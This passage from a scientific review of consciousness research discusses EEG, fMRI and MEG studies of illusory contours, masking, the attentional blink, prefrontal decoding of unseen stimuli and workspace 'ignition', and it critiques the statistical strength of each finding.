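A classifier was then used to distinguish illusory figures from controls by their EEG responses. It was trained on data from a separate task in which people looked for repeated figures, so it could not rely on activity linked to answering the question about surfaces. Its accuracy peaked at 264 milliseconds, based mainly on signals from electrodes over the occipital cortex. Across 12 pairs of figures, the classifier's accuracy explained 61% of the variation in how well volunteers detected the surface.

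Masks sharply reduced this peak (p < 0.001). The blink did not reduce it significantly (p = 0.17), although it had impaired detection. Some visual processing survived strong masks, because a classifier could still distinguish high-contrast from low-contrast figures at 80 to 90 milliseconds. Fahrenfort and colleagues concluded that masking destroys the integration of the figure but spares the feedforward sweep, while the blink spares both.

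They also trained a classifier on the first black figures, which volunteers had judged consciously. It showed a second peak at 406 milliseconds, with the scalp distribution of a P3b. The attentional blink and masking reduced this peak in the same pattern as they affected the volunteers' answers.

Two details weaken the conclusion. First, the effect of the blink was non-significant, but with only 11 participants the study could have missed a real effect. The published statistics imply that the blink explained about 18% of the relevant variation in the classifier's accuracy, compared with 79% for masking. Second, when the experimenters used the classifier trained on the first figures, the blink reduced the peak at 264 milliseconds (p = 0.017), though by less than it reduced detection.

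The classifier also worked on all the short-interval trials, including those on which people correctly reported the surface, so its success does not directly show that it decoded illusions people had missed. If, for example, people detected 80% of surfaces at the long interval and 50% at the short one, and only detected surfaces produced the signal, decoding at the short interval should be about five eighths as good as at the long one. If decoding is equally good at both intervals, undetected surfaces must contribute to it. The argument therefore depends on the size of the drop, which can be estimated only roughly from 11 people.

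### Matching the two kinds of blindness

The masks in that experiment pushed detection close to chance, while the attentional blink left it well above chance. Masking might have weakened the brain signal more simply because it impaired performance more. In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) adjusted the contrast of the masks until volunteers did equally well in the two conditions.

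Thirty volunteers looked for a Kanizsa triangle in two black figures within a red stream. In the masked condition, the second figure came 900 milliseconds after the first, and three 17-millisecond masks followed it. In the blink condition, the gap was 200 or 300 milliseconds and there were no masks. Detection was nearly identical in the two conditions (p = 0.54), and so was people's ability to tell when they had answered correctly (p = 0.48).

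The figure also contained three white circles with two legs each, and these legs could line up to form an ordinary triangle without an illusory surface. Rotating the whole figure changed which parts of the image were high in contrast, so the researchers could track contrast, the alignment of lines (collinearity) and the illusion separately.

| Time after the figure | What the classifier detected | Masking | Blink | Masking against blink at equal performance |
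|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–95 ms | Local contrast | Slightly reduced | No detectable effect | No significant difference |
| 140–190 ms | Aligned lines | Reduced | Reduced | Masking did more damage |
| 200–250 ms | Illusory triangle | Strongly reduced | Reduced | Masking did more damage |
| 375–475 ms | Illusory triangle | Reduced | Reduced | No significant difference |

In a sample almost three times as large, the blink clearly reduced the peak at 200 to 250 milliseconds (p < 0.001), contrary to the earlier finding that it leaves this signal untouched. Masking still reduced the peak more than the blink did (p < 0.001), even though people saw the triangle equally well in both conditions.

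To isolate the illusion, Noorman and colleagues trained one classifier on the ordinary triangle and another on the illusory one, using recordings from a separate session. They then tested how well each classifier detected the illusory triangle in the main experiment. Both triangles have aligned edges, but only one has an illusory surface, so any advantage for the second classifier should reflect the illusion itself. The test gives a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none.

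At 200 to 250 milliseconds, the second classifier had a clear advantage without a mask or blink (a Bayes factor of 128). During the blink, it still had an advantage (p = 0.018), but the Bayes factor was only 2.8. Under masking, it had no advantage (p = 0.98), and the data were about five times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The researchers concluded that masking abolishes processing specific to the illusion and that the blink leaves it intact.

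The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The evidence that the blink did no damage is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.3 in favour of no effect. The direct comparison of masking and the blink was barely significant (p = 0.039), with a Bayes factor of 2.2.

It is also uncertain whether the illusion signal reflects feedback and the earlier signal reflects lateral connections. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the two kinds of connection do not have such clearly separate roles in animal studies. Another pointed out that both triangles have the same shape, which higher areas might also recognise. Noorman and colleagues accepted the second point as an alternative explanation.

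The volunteers performed above chance in both conditions, and the researchers did not sort trials into seen and unseen because such sorting creates selection problems. This leaves two explanations of the difference. Undetected triangles may produce the illusion signal during the blink but not under masking, or masking may weaken the signal even on trials when people see the triangle, since a masked figure is a weaker stimulus. Under either explanation, the early signal differed in strength between two conditions with the same level of detection, so its strength does not determine whether people can report what they saw.

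Experiments that sort trials by whether people reported the stimulus give mixed results. According to *The neural representations of detected and missed visual stimuli*, early sensory responses to letters in the attentional blink were similar whether people reported the letters or missed them. With tilted patterns, however, EEG signals contained less information about the tilt when people missed the target. Neither experiment used an illusion, so neither shows whether feedback persists on missed trials.

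### When the inducing shapes are invisible

If feedback builds the illusory triangle without awareness, people might see it even when they can't see the Pac-Men, as long as the space between them stays in view. *Contextual Illusions Reveal the Limit of Unconscious Visual Processing* (Harris, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2011) tested this with continuous flash suppression. The researchers hid the Pac-Men by showing flashing patterns to the other eye, and left the area of the triangle's sides clear. Seven volunteers judged whether the triangle pointed left or right. They were correct 97% of the time without the flashing patterns and 51% of the time with them, which is no better than guessing.

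Unlike the illusory contour, a simpler illusion survived the same method of suppression. A grey disc looks brighter on a dark background than on a light one, and volunteers still saw this difference on 74% of trials when they reported that the background was invisible. They could not say which side of the background was darker (51% correct). This brightness contrast seems to depend on early processing of each eye's separate signals.

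Flash suppression might have failed to produce the triangle for reasons unrelated to awareness. Many neurons that respond to illusory contours combine signals from both eyes, which flash suppression disrupts. The flashing patterns could also have drowned out a faint triangle. Banica and Schwarzkopf therefore showed the same images to both eyes and used ordinary masks. They also included a real triangle, only slightly brighter than the background, to check that people could have seen a faint shape.

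Seventeen volunteers correctly identified the direction of the real triangle on 71% of masked trials. For the illusory triangle, they were correct on 51% of masked trials and 99% of unmasked trials. In a separate test, they could not tell which masked corner shape contained the right angle (48% correct).

Because those shapes appeared for only 17 milliseconds at a time, feedback might not have had time to form. In a second experiment, the shapes flickered for half a second with their contrast reversing 120 times a second, which made them invisible. Five practised observers judged whether a dot lay to the left or right of the edge of a square. They could detect a displacement of 0.08 degrees of visual angle when the illusory edge was visible, compared with 0.21 degrees when there was no edge. With invisible shapes, the threshold was 0.20 degrees, almost the same as with no edge.

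Banica and Schwarzkopf acknowledge that most of these tests of chance performance gave only weak evidence that people were guessing. But the result was the same across three ways of hiding the shapes.

These results fit the EEG experiments, because flash suppression and masking weaken the stimulus itself, and masking abolished the illusion signal in Noorman's experiment. They do not contradict the blink results, in which the eyes receive a strong stimulus and only attention is missing. But given these results, we should not expect feedback to build illusory surfaces under every kind of unawareness. The method of preventing awareness also matters for simpler grouping. Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2018) found that grouped elements people reported as invisible influenced later responses under masking but not under flash suppression.

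### Feedback without consciousness, or experience without access

In the blink results, local feedback continues even when reports fail. This feedback is therefore not sufficient for consciousness if consciousness means access, but if it means experience, the recordings may show experiences that people could not report.

Workspace theorists expected this pattern. In the scheme Dehaene and colleagues published in 2006, a preconscious stimulus triggers recurrent activity in sensory areas but no ignition, while a subliminal one triggers little or no recurrent activity. A reviewer of Noorman and colleagues' paper read the results as confirming this distinction between two levels of unconscious processing. Another argued that the processing of the illusion belongs to unconscious perception if it can be present or absent at the same level of visibility.

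Lamme and Block can accept all these measurements. On their view, a person in the attentional blink may experience the triangle briefly but lose it before the information reaches the systems that control reports, much as the person in conversation heard the drill before noticing it. Replying to the reviewer, Noorman and colleagues agreed that the interpretation depends on how consciousness is defined, and they removed a sentence linking their results to conscious experience.

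Block's case for such experiences draws partly on memory experiments. People who see a crowded display and are then cued to any one part of it can often report that part, although they could not have reported everything. This suggests that they had a rich representation of the display before the cue. Critics reply that a cue can trigger a conscious perception after the display has gone, so what people report may not be what they experienced before the cue. Fahrenfort and colleagues argued that their experiment resolves this problem because it measures the representation without a cue. The experiment supports the existence of an integrated representation without access, but the EEG cannot show whether anyone experiences that representation, which is the point in dispute.

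*The methodological puzzle* (2018) states the opposing view, the access hypothesis, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if its content is directly available to the person without further processing. A triangle shown during the attentional blink would probably not meet this condition, because it needs amplification before the person can use it. But that is a reason to call the triangle unconscious only if one already accepts the hypothesis.

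Experimenters could sort the blink trials more carefully by asking for a visibility rating and a forced choice about the illusory surface on each trial, and by including enough catch trials to measure the criterion. If the illusion signal disappeared when people reported no experience and guessed at chance, the blink results would no longer support feedback without access. If it remained, access theorists would have a clearer example of unconscious feedback, and Lamme and Block would have one of unreportable experience.

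Noorman and colleagues propose combining their EEG markers with no-report paradigms to test whether the early or the late signal tracks perception when people don't have to report what they see. This would still not separate experience from access, and *The methodological puzzle* questions whether such paradigms can resolve the question.

A better test would use people or animals that both sides regard as unconscious. If the Kanizsa signal persisted under deep anaesthesia, and feedback produced it, local feedback could not be sufficient for experience on either side's definition. Banica and Schwarzkopf mention recordings of responses to illusory contours in the visual cortex of anaesthetised animals. These would be a counterexample only if it were shown that the responses depend on feedback and not on lateral connections, and that the anaesthesia was deep enough to abolish experience.

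## Activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex

Many experiments have found more activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex when people see a stimulus than when they miss it. In the 2001 masking experiment, for example, these areas responded detectably only to the words that volunteers could read.

Workspace and higher-order theories both give the prefrontal and parietal cortex a central role, but they differ on how much activity there should accompany awareness. In workspace theories, these areas broadcast a content to the rest of the brain, so awareness should come with strong activity across both. In higher-order theories, they represent or assess what the visual cortex has registered. Morales and Lau (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, point out that this might add very little to the overall level of activity.

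An unseen stimulus could affect these areas in three ways. It could raise their activity, change how they control a task, or produce a pattern of activity that differs according to what the stimulus was. The third effect would mean that the areas carry the stimulus's content. This matters most for workspace theory, because the workspace is supposed to broadcast content.

### Raised activity

Electrodes inside the brain have picked up frontal and parietal responses to stimuli that people missed. Stockart and colleagues describe a study of nine patients who looked for faces near the threshold of visibility. At one group of sites, including parts of the inferior frontal, orbitofrontal and posterior parietal cortex, activity first rose for both seen and missed faces, then fell below its starting level. After 600 milliseconds it rose again, but only for seen faces. In another study, 13 patients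 watched for rare letters. Subliminal letters evoked an earlier and briefer P3 than visible letters did, and no detectable response in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. An early frontal response is therefore a poor marker of awareness, but a late one is still a candidate.

Absence seizures are brief seizures, often in children, in which a person stops moving and stares, with impaired consciousness. If frontal and parietal activity rose while the person was unresponsive, high activity there could not be sufficient for being conscious.

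In 2010, Bai and colleagues found increases in the fMRI signal, but their timing weakens the counterexample. According to *Clinical and experimental insight into pathophysiology, comorbidity and therapy of absence seizures*, the increases began 14 seconds before any sign of the seizure in behaviour or EEG. Once the seizure started, the signal in the same areas fell, and it could stay low for up to 10 seconds after the seizure ended. Because the fMRI signal trails neural activity by several seconds, the early increase probably reflects a time when the child was still conscious. The fall at onset is closer to what workspace theorists expect.

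Carney and Jackson (2014), in *Insights into the Mechanisms of Absence Seizure Generation*, describe a common network of the thalamus and the midline and lateral parietal cortex, but the areas with early increases also differ from child to child. Some absence seizures do not disrupt behaviour. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures*, compared seizures that impaired performance on a task with seizures that did not. An increase during a seizure is therefore evidence against a marker only if researchers tested the child's responses during that seizure.

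### Unseen signals and the control of a task

Cognitive control is the ability to direct behaviour according to a goal, for instance by switching tasks or holding back a movement. It depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex. Leonard and Chiu note in *What You Set Is Not What You See* that people often assume cognitive control requires consciousness.

In *Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex*, Lau and Passingham (2007) tested this assumption with fMRI. *Unconscious Priming of Task-Switching Generalizes to an Untrained Task* describes the procedure. Volunteers saw a word and judged either whether it had two syllables or whether it was concrete. A diamond or a square shown just before the word indicated which judgement to make. Before this instruction, another diamond or square appeared for 33 milliseconds, and volunteers could not identify it.

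When the hidden shape stood for the other task, volunteers performed worse. Activity fell in the areas they needed for the instructed task and rose in the areas for the other one. Lau and Passingham concluded that volunteers had engaged in the wrong task and were not just distracted. The effect was also linked to activity in the middle part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. In 2006, they had linked that region to awareness in an experiment where volunteers identified shapes equally well in two conditions but reported seeing them more often in one.

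The evidence that volunteers were unaware of the hidden shapes is unusually good. They identified the shapes no better than chance, and the effect was stronger when visibility was near zero than when it was significantly higher. If a few partly seen shapes had caused the effect, it should have grown with visibility.

*Consciousness and cognitive control* describes an experiment by Simon van Gaal and colleagues on the ability to stop an action. Volunteers responded quickly to a stimulus unless a stop signal followed. Masks sometimes made the stop signal invisible, but volunteers still withheld some responses on those trials and made the others more slowly.

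The same group then used fMRI with a related task, in which volunteers pressed a button for a ring unless a "no-go" signal came before it. When the signal was strongly masked, they did not see it and usually pressed. Unconscious inhibition is measured as the average response time after hidden no-go signals minus the average after hidden go signals (*Unconscious response inhibition differences between table tennis athletes and non-athletes*). In *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network*, van Gaal and colleagues (2010) reported that hidden no-go signals could activate the inferior frontal cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that helps control movement. People with more activation in this network slowed down more.

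This control can be flexible. In *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*, the meaning of the hidden signal changed from trial to trial, so volunteers could not rely on a fixed habit. Hidden no-go signals still slowed responses. They also evoked the N2 and the P3, two waves over the front and centre of the head that usually accompany deliberate stopping. Both waves were smaller than with visible signals.

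Unseen signals also seem to engage less of the network. *Comparing the Neural Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Control* used the Stroop effect, the interference from a colour word that conflicts with the colour a person must name. Visible conflict activated a wide frontal and parietal network, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Hidden conflict activated only the medial frontal cortex and the precuneus, a parietal area near the midline. In the medial frontal cortex, 68 of the 77 voxels (small cubes of the scanned brain) that responded to hidden conflict also responded to visible conflict.

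Given these results, a response to a signal in the prefrontal control system doesn't establish that the person saw the signal. But the volunteers had already set that system up consciously. *Momentary Conscious Pairing Eliminates Unconscious-Stimulus Influences on Task Selection* points out that participants in the task-choice experiments had deliberately linked each shape to a task and were looking for those shapes as instructions, so a hidden shape may only have triggered a plan that was already in place. The experiments also compared different kinds of hidden signal while volunteers performed a conscious task, so they show small changes in a network that was already active.

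Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson (2025), in *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, found prefrontal activation with unconscious stimuli, but not the expected selective shift of attention.

### Reading content from a brain scan

The older way to compare two conditions in fMRI is to average the signal over an area and subtract one average from the other, which can miss information. For example, one voxel might give a signal of 6 for animals and 2 for tools, while its neighbour gives 2 for animals and 6 for tools. The average is 4 for both categories, even though the two voxels together distinguish them perfectly.

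Pattern decoding looks for such differences:

1. Researchers take the signals from a group of voxels on each trial, often all the voxels in a small sphere.
2. They give a classifier most of the trials, labelled by category, and it finds the combination of voxels that best separates the categories.
3. They test the classifier on the remaining trials. With two equally common categories, guessing gives 50% correct.
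4. They move the sphere through the brain and repeat the procedure, which produces a map of where activity carries the information.

Researchers can also train a classifier on seen stimuli and test it on unseen ones. If this cross-decoding works, seen and unseen stimuli must evoke partly similar patterns of activity.

Researchers use representational similarity analysis to study how an area's responses to many pictures relate to each other, whereas decoding shows only that the area distinguishes two categories. They measure the dissimilarity of each pair of pictures as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the patterns of activity the two pictures evoke. Identical patterns score 0, and unrelated ones score about 1. With 96 pictures, there are 96 × 95 / 2, or 4,560, pairs. The researchers then calculate the same scores from a computer model, such as a neural network that recognises images,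 and correlate the two sets. A positive correlation means that pictures the model represents similarly also tend to evoke similar activity in that area.

### Unseen pictures and sentences

Three fMRI studies looked beyond the visual cortex for representations of stimuli that participants did not consciously see. *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* (Mei and Soto, 2025) reanalysed an experiment that Mei, Soto and Roberto Santana published in 2022. *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* (Dijkstra, van Gaal and colleagues, 2021) compared visible, masked and imagined pictures. *Neural Correlates of Subliminal Language Processing* (Axelrod, Bar and colleagues, 2014) used whole sentences hidden from awareness.

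| | Mei and Soto | Dijkstra and colleagues | Axelrod and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers analysed | 7 | 35 | 15 |
| How the stimulus was hidden | Visual noise before and after a brief picture | Mask immediately after a 17-millisecond picture | Continuous flash suppression for 10 seconds |
| What the classifier distinguished | Animate from inanimate pictures | Four pictures, two at a time | Sentences from random letter strings |
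| What counted as unseen | Trials rated "no experience" | All trials with the immediate mask | Blocks on which volunteers said they had guessed |
| Volunteers' own performance | At chance in four, above chance in three | d′ of 0.05 | 51.7% correct |
| Frontal decoding of unseen stimuli | Above chance in the full group, not significant in the four at chance | 52% at best | 54.7% in one of four frontal regions |

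Mei and Soto's seven volunteers each judged 1,728 pictures over six days, far more than in most scanning experiments. The original analysis decoded the category of unseen pictures from the fusiform, parietal and prefrontal cortex in most volunteers. The reanalysis trained a classifier on one person's data and tested it on another's, for all 42 pairings. The classifier succeeded in the ventral visual, parietal and prefrontal cortex on seen trials, on unseen trials, and when trained on seen trials and tested on unseen ones. Representational similarity analysis, with the neural network ResNet50 as the model, produced similarly widespread maps.

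The effects are small. Mei and Soto measured decoding by the probability that the classifier scores a random animate trial as more "animate" than a random inanimate one, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing. The scale on their decoding maps ends at 0.55, though a few voxels may exceed it. The scale on the similarity maps ends at a correlation of 0.03 for both seen and unseen pictures, so much of the weakness probably comes from noise in the scans. The statistical test treated the 42 pairings as independent, although each person appears in 12 of them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

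Results from the four volunteers who guessed at chance are the most informative. Their similarity maps still included frontal and parietal regions, but decoding succeeded only in visual and parietal areas. Mei and Soto attribute the loss of prefrontal decoding to the smaller sample, which may be right. Another possibility is that, in the three volunteers who guessed above chance, the classifier detected the guess in the prefrontal cortex instead of the picture. Volunteers had to judge every picture, including the ones they did not see, and these three tended to guess the correct category. A classifier can't detect the category this way when guesses are unrelated to it.

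Dijkstra and colleagues kept all 184 trials with the immediate mask, so they avoided the problems of post hoc sorting. They could decode unseen pictures only in left high-level visual cortex, the temporal pole and the lateral frontal cortex. The frontal cluster contained 62 voxels, compared with 1,738 in the largest frontal cluster for visible pictures.

Dijkstra and colleagues also found no cross-decoding between unseen and visible pictures in any area, whereas Mei and Soto did. Dijkstra and colleagues concede that their decoding of unseen pictures may have been too weak to reveal an overlap. Different methods of hiding pictures also affect the brain differently, so the two results needn't conflict.

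Axelrod and colleagues used richer stimuli. In each 10-second block, volunteers viewed either four six-word sentences or strings of scrambled letters, one string at a time. After each block, they said which kind of text it was and whether they had known or guessed. They answered "guessed" on about 80% of blocks, and said afterwards that they had not seen a single letter on those blocks. A classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart in the left middle frontal gyrus, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, and in a language area of the left temporal lobe (56.2%), but not in the left inferior frontal gyrus (49.1%), which contains Broca's area, a key region for language. Average activity did not distinguish the two kinds of text in any region.

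### Partly seen trials

Critics of these studies can argue that weak decoding comes from a few stimuli that people partly saw. This objection is strongest where researchers selected trials by the volunteers' own reports of what they saw. In Mei and Soto's data, three of the seven people could still classify pictures that they rated as "no experience". Pictures rated unseen also appeared for 25 milliseconds on average, compared with 47 for clearly seen ones, so the two sets of trials differed in stimulus duration as well as in awareness.

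A small number of clearly seen trials can't explain the result of Dijkstra and colleagues. For an unbiased observer, their volunteers' d′ of 0.05 for masked pictures corresponds to about 51% correct, and the d′ of 3.74 for visible pictures to about 97%. If the masked trials were a mixture of clear sight and pure guessing, volunteers would have seen about 2% of them. Frontal decoding reached 53% for visible pictures, so those trials would have raised accuracy for masked pictures by less than 0.1 percentage points, but it was 2 points above chance. Both decoding accuracies are probably inflated, because each is the highest value on its map.

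A faint impression on many trials is harder to rule out. The d′ of 0.05 was not significantly different from zero, but the Bayes factor was too close to 1 to favour either a difference or no difference. Axelrod and colleagues can't make the same comparison, because volunteers said they knew the answer on fewer than eight blocks per condition on average. Their classifier's 54.7% is also only 3 percentage points above the volunteers' 51.7%, a gap not much larger than the standard error of the volunteers' scores.

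The frontal and parietal cortices probably carry some information about stimuli that people cannot report. Mei and Soto's data provide better evidence for this in parietal than in prefrontal cortex, and the prefrontal effects in the other two studies are small and local.

### What unseen content means for the theories

Mei and Soto conclude that the frontal and parietal cortex is unlikely to create awareness by broadcasting information. They argue that workspace theory predicts a sharp difference between conscious and unconscious processing in these areas, so a classifier trained on consciously seen pictures should not work on unseen ones.

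The data do not establish this conclusion, because a classifier can detect information in an area even if the signal is too weak or brief for other parts of the brain to use. Workspace theorists can accept such traces and reserve the term "broadcast" for strong, widespread activity that lasts. fMRI is too slow to distinguish brief responses from sustained ones, a distinction central to the idea of ignition. Axelrod and colleagues considered their result inconsistent with the original workspace theory but possibly consistent with a later version, because the activity was confined to one region. Dijkstra and colleagues also found stronger coupling between the left visual area and the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for visible than for masked pictures.

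Mei and Soto suggest that these areas may instead represent the brain's own perceptions, as higher-order theories propose. But their experiment showed that the areas contained information about pictures, which higher-order theories allow but do not specifically predict. It did not measure representations of the brain's own perceptions.

### A subtle pattern instead of raised activity

Morales and Lau defend the role of the prefrontal cortex more generally. Lau is a leading proponent of higher-order theories. They argue that conscious and unconscious perception share most of their mechanisms, and that the remaining difference is a specific pattern of prefrontal activity. Single prefrontal neurons respond to combinations of features that change with the context, so average activity is a poor guide to what the area is doing. Comparing strong, well-recognised stimuli with weak ones will reveal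 large differences, but many of these may reflect the strength of the stimulus or how well people perform rather than awareness.

Part of their case comes from people whose prefrontal cortex was damaged or disrupted by magnetic pulses. In several experiments, these people could still identify stimuli normally, but either they reported seeing fewer of them or their ratings of what they saw were a worse guide to whether they were correct. In one group of patients, the ability to judge their own accuracy fell by about half.

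Morales and Lau also cite a comparison of three models of a masking experiment. In the first, a single source of evidence drives both the identification of a shape and the visibility rating. In the second, conscious and unconscious streams process the shape in parallel. In the third, a later stage assesses evidence from an earlier one and adds its own noise. The third model fitted best, and it explains how a change at the later stage could alter visibility ratings without affecting identification. Morales and Lau acknowledge that this result comes from one set of data.

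If they are right, the results with unseen primes and pictures do not refute prefrontal accounts of consciousness. They show that prefrontal activity, or even information about the stimulus in that area, is not enough for awareness, which higher-order theorists never claimed it was. But this makes the marker much harder to test. Morales and Lau warn against relying on null results from fMRI and EEG because these methods can miss a subtle pattern. If a prefrontal signal without awareness doesn't count against the theory either, its defenders, like those of the P3b, must say in advance which pattern would. The experiments on damage and magnetic pulses also measured people's judgements, so a change in the response criterion could explain a drop in "seen" reports without a loss of experience.

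One candidate for such a pattern is a signal of how vivid an experience is, whatever its content. Barnett, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness*, reanalysed magnetic recordings from 17 people who had rated masked squares and diamonds on the Perceptual Awareness Scale. The pattern for each rating was similar across the two shapes, and neighbouring ratings had similar patterns. Barnett and colleagues also found such signals in visual, parietal and frontal cortex, using fMRI data that Dijkstra and colleagues had collected while people viewed visible pictures. They did not try to separate vividness from attention, arousal or performance. The ratings also depend on the criteria people set, so the signal may reflect the judgement as much as the experience.

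### Prefrontal activity without a report

Those who argue that the prefrontal cortex has a role in consciousness must also show that its activity reflects perception and not reporting. Stockart and colleagues describe two studies in which epilepsy patients looked for faint striped patterns but could not prepare their answer for 650 milliseconds. The prefrontal cortex still responded more strongly to patterns that patients saw, regardless of contrast. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, responses began at two different times, and the researchers suggested that the earlier ones reflect perception. Patients could still think about the pattern during the delay, so the delay rules out only response preparation as an explanation for the activity.

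Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, did not ask for reports of what was seen. They showed two macaques, neither trained to report, patterns that drifted upwards in one eye and downwards in the other, so that perception alternated between them. They inferred what the monkeys saw from a reflex in which the eyes follow the perceived motion, and recorded 987 units (single neurons or small groups) in the prefrontal cortex. A classifier could decode the perceived direction from these units on single trials. In control experiments, decoding of the stimulus also worked when the monkeys suppressed the eye movements.

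Of the 364 units that preferred one direction of motion in a comparison without rivalry, 76% fired more on average when the monkey perceived that direction. The difference was significant in 40% of them, while 4% showed a significant difference the other way. This is strong evidence that prefrontal activity follows perception even without a deliberate report, at least in these two monkeys, although they may still have attended to the motion they perceived.

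The rivalry result is weaker evidence that such activity requires perception. The unseen direction was always the opposite of the seen one, so a classifier that identifies the perceived direction can't show whether the prefrontal cortex also represents the unseen direction more weakly.

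## Sudden amplification and lasting activity

Workspace theorists care more about how a brain response develops than about where it occurs. On their account, a stimulus becomes conscious when activity suddenly grows, spreads and then keeps itself going. They call this ignition and treat the P3b as its marker in scalp recordings. They predict that unseen stimuli evoke only activity that fades.

### How ignition works

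According to Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, a stimulus first sends a brief wave of excitation up from the sensory areas through fast AMPA receptors. The size and duration of the wave depend on the strength of the stimulus. Higher areas then send signals back through slower NMDA receptors and excite the neurons that excited them. If the wave is strong enough, each round strengthens the next until the network stays active without the stimulus, while a weaker wave dies away. The active workspace neurons inhibit the others, so the workspace holds one content at a time.

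A toy calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Let x be the activity of a network that excites itself, and suppose that each round changes it as follows:

next x = 10x² / (x² + 16)

Activity stays constant if x is exactly 0, 2 or 8. Below 2 it shrinks with every round, and between 2 and 8 it grows towards 8.

| Starting activity | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
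| 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| 4.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Inputs of 1.9 and 2.1 are almost the same but end at opposite extremes. The weaker one still takes several rounds to disappear, so a recording after four rounds would show activity without ignition. The theory itself therefore predicts some lingering activity after an unseen stimulus, especially one that nearly crossed the threshold.

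More realistic simulations behave similarly. In a model based on the measured connections of the macaque cortex, activity ignited late and suddenly once a strong enough signal reached the prefrontal cortex. Some causal evidence also supports a role for feedback. When experimenters switched off the signals that a higher motor area sends back to the touch cortex in mice, the late amplification weakened and the mice no longer detected touches.

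### All-or-none and graded responses

Many researchers have taken an S-shaped curve of average brain response against sound strength, flat at first and then steep around the threshold of hearing, as a sign of ignition. But Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report* that two different processes can produce this curve. In a graded process, every trial at a given loudness evokes a similar response, and the size of that response increases steeply with loudness near the threshold. In an all-or-none process, each trial evokes either a full response or none, and louder sounds evoke full responses more often.

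Suppose a full response is 10 units and a sound at the threshold evokes 5 on average. If the process is graded, nearly every trial gives about 5. If it is all-or-none, half the trials give about 0 and half about 10. With random noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, the standard deviation across trials at the threshold is 1 for the graded process and about 5 for the all-or-none one. For very faint or very loud sounds, it is about 1 for both. Variability therefore stays constant across sound levels if the process is graded and peaks at the threshold if it is all-or-none.

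Sergent and colleagues looked for this hump with EEG. Twenty volunteers heard vowels in continuous noise at five levels of loudness around the threshold. In one session, they identified each vowel and rated how well they had heard it. In the other, they did unrelated tasks and never had to respond to the sounds.

When volunteers reported on the vowels, the variability of the brain response peaked near the threshold from about 250 milliseconds. The graded model fitted the recordings better before then, and the all-or-none model fitted better for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds. On trials where the vowel was not heard, activity at 300 to 400 milliseconds was close to the level for noise alone, however loud the vowel.

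The fitted model also predicted which vowels people would report hearing, even though it was fitted without their reports. When a heard trial was paired with an unheard one, the heard trial had the stronger sign of ignition about three times out of four. The exceptions may come from noise in the EEG or from ignition without hearing, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The hump also occurred in the session without reports, but at slightly louder levels, as expected when people pay less attention. The P300 disappeared, but other late activity lasted until about 700 milliseconds. The experimenters asked volunteers at random moments what was on their minds, and 19% of the answers were "the sound". The late activity predicted these answers too.

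This is good evidence that the all-or-none response isn't just a by-product of choosing an answer. It may still reflect attention, since attending to the sound on only some trials would also produce a hump. It is also unclear how far the activity spread in the session without reports. The estimated sources included inferior frontal cortex, but Sergent and colleagues acknowledge that this could be spillover from the temporal lobes. They suggest that conscious access without a task uses only part of the workspace, and they call this part a "global playground".

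### Late signals from unseen targets

Two experiments using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity, found late information about an unseen stimulus. Such information should not exist if unheard sounds leave the brain at its resting level after 250 milliseconds and unseen stimuli do the same.

Salti, Monto and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, combined MEG with EEG. Twelve volunteers saw a short line at one of eight places, followed by a mask. They immediately indicated where the line had been, then said whether they had seen it. They were to answer "unseen" only if they had no perception of its location. They chose the right place on 86.6% of seen trials and 50.7% of unseen trials, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

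A classifier then estimated the line's position from the recordings. Its average probability for the correct place was as follows in the late period, from 271 to 800 milliseconds:

| Trials | Probability for the correct place |
|---|---|
| Seen, correct answer | 16.2% |
| Unseen, correct answer | 15.5% |
| Unseen, wrong answer | 14.3% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

The brain therefore kept some information about the line for up to 800 milliseconds, even when people denied seeing it and pointed to the wrong place. Until about 270 milliseconds, results on correct trials were the same whether or not people had seen the line.

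Afterwards, a classifier trained on unseen trials worked equally well on seen ones, but one trained on seen trials did worse on unseen ones. Seen trials thus seem to contain the information present on unseen trials and additional information, which Salti and colleagues traced to the superior parietal and superior frontal cortex. They could not determine whether the addition was a new pattern or a stronger version of the old one.

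They also trained a classifier at one moment and tested it at others to find out how long each pattern of activity lasted. On seen trials, a new pattern replaced the previous one roughly every 160 milliseconds. On unseen trials, a weaker pattern lasted longer, and classifiers kept at least half their performance for an average of 382 milliseconds after the moment of training, compared with 201 milliseconds on seen trials.

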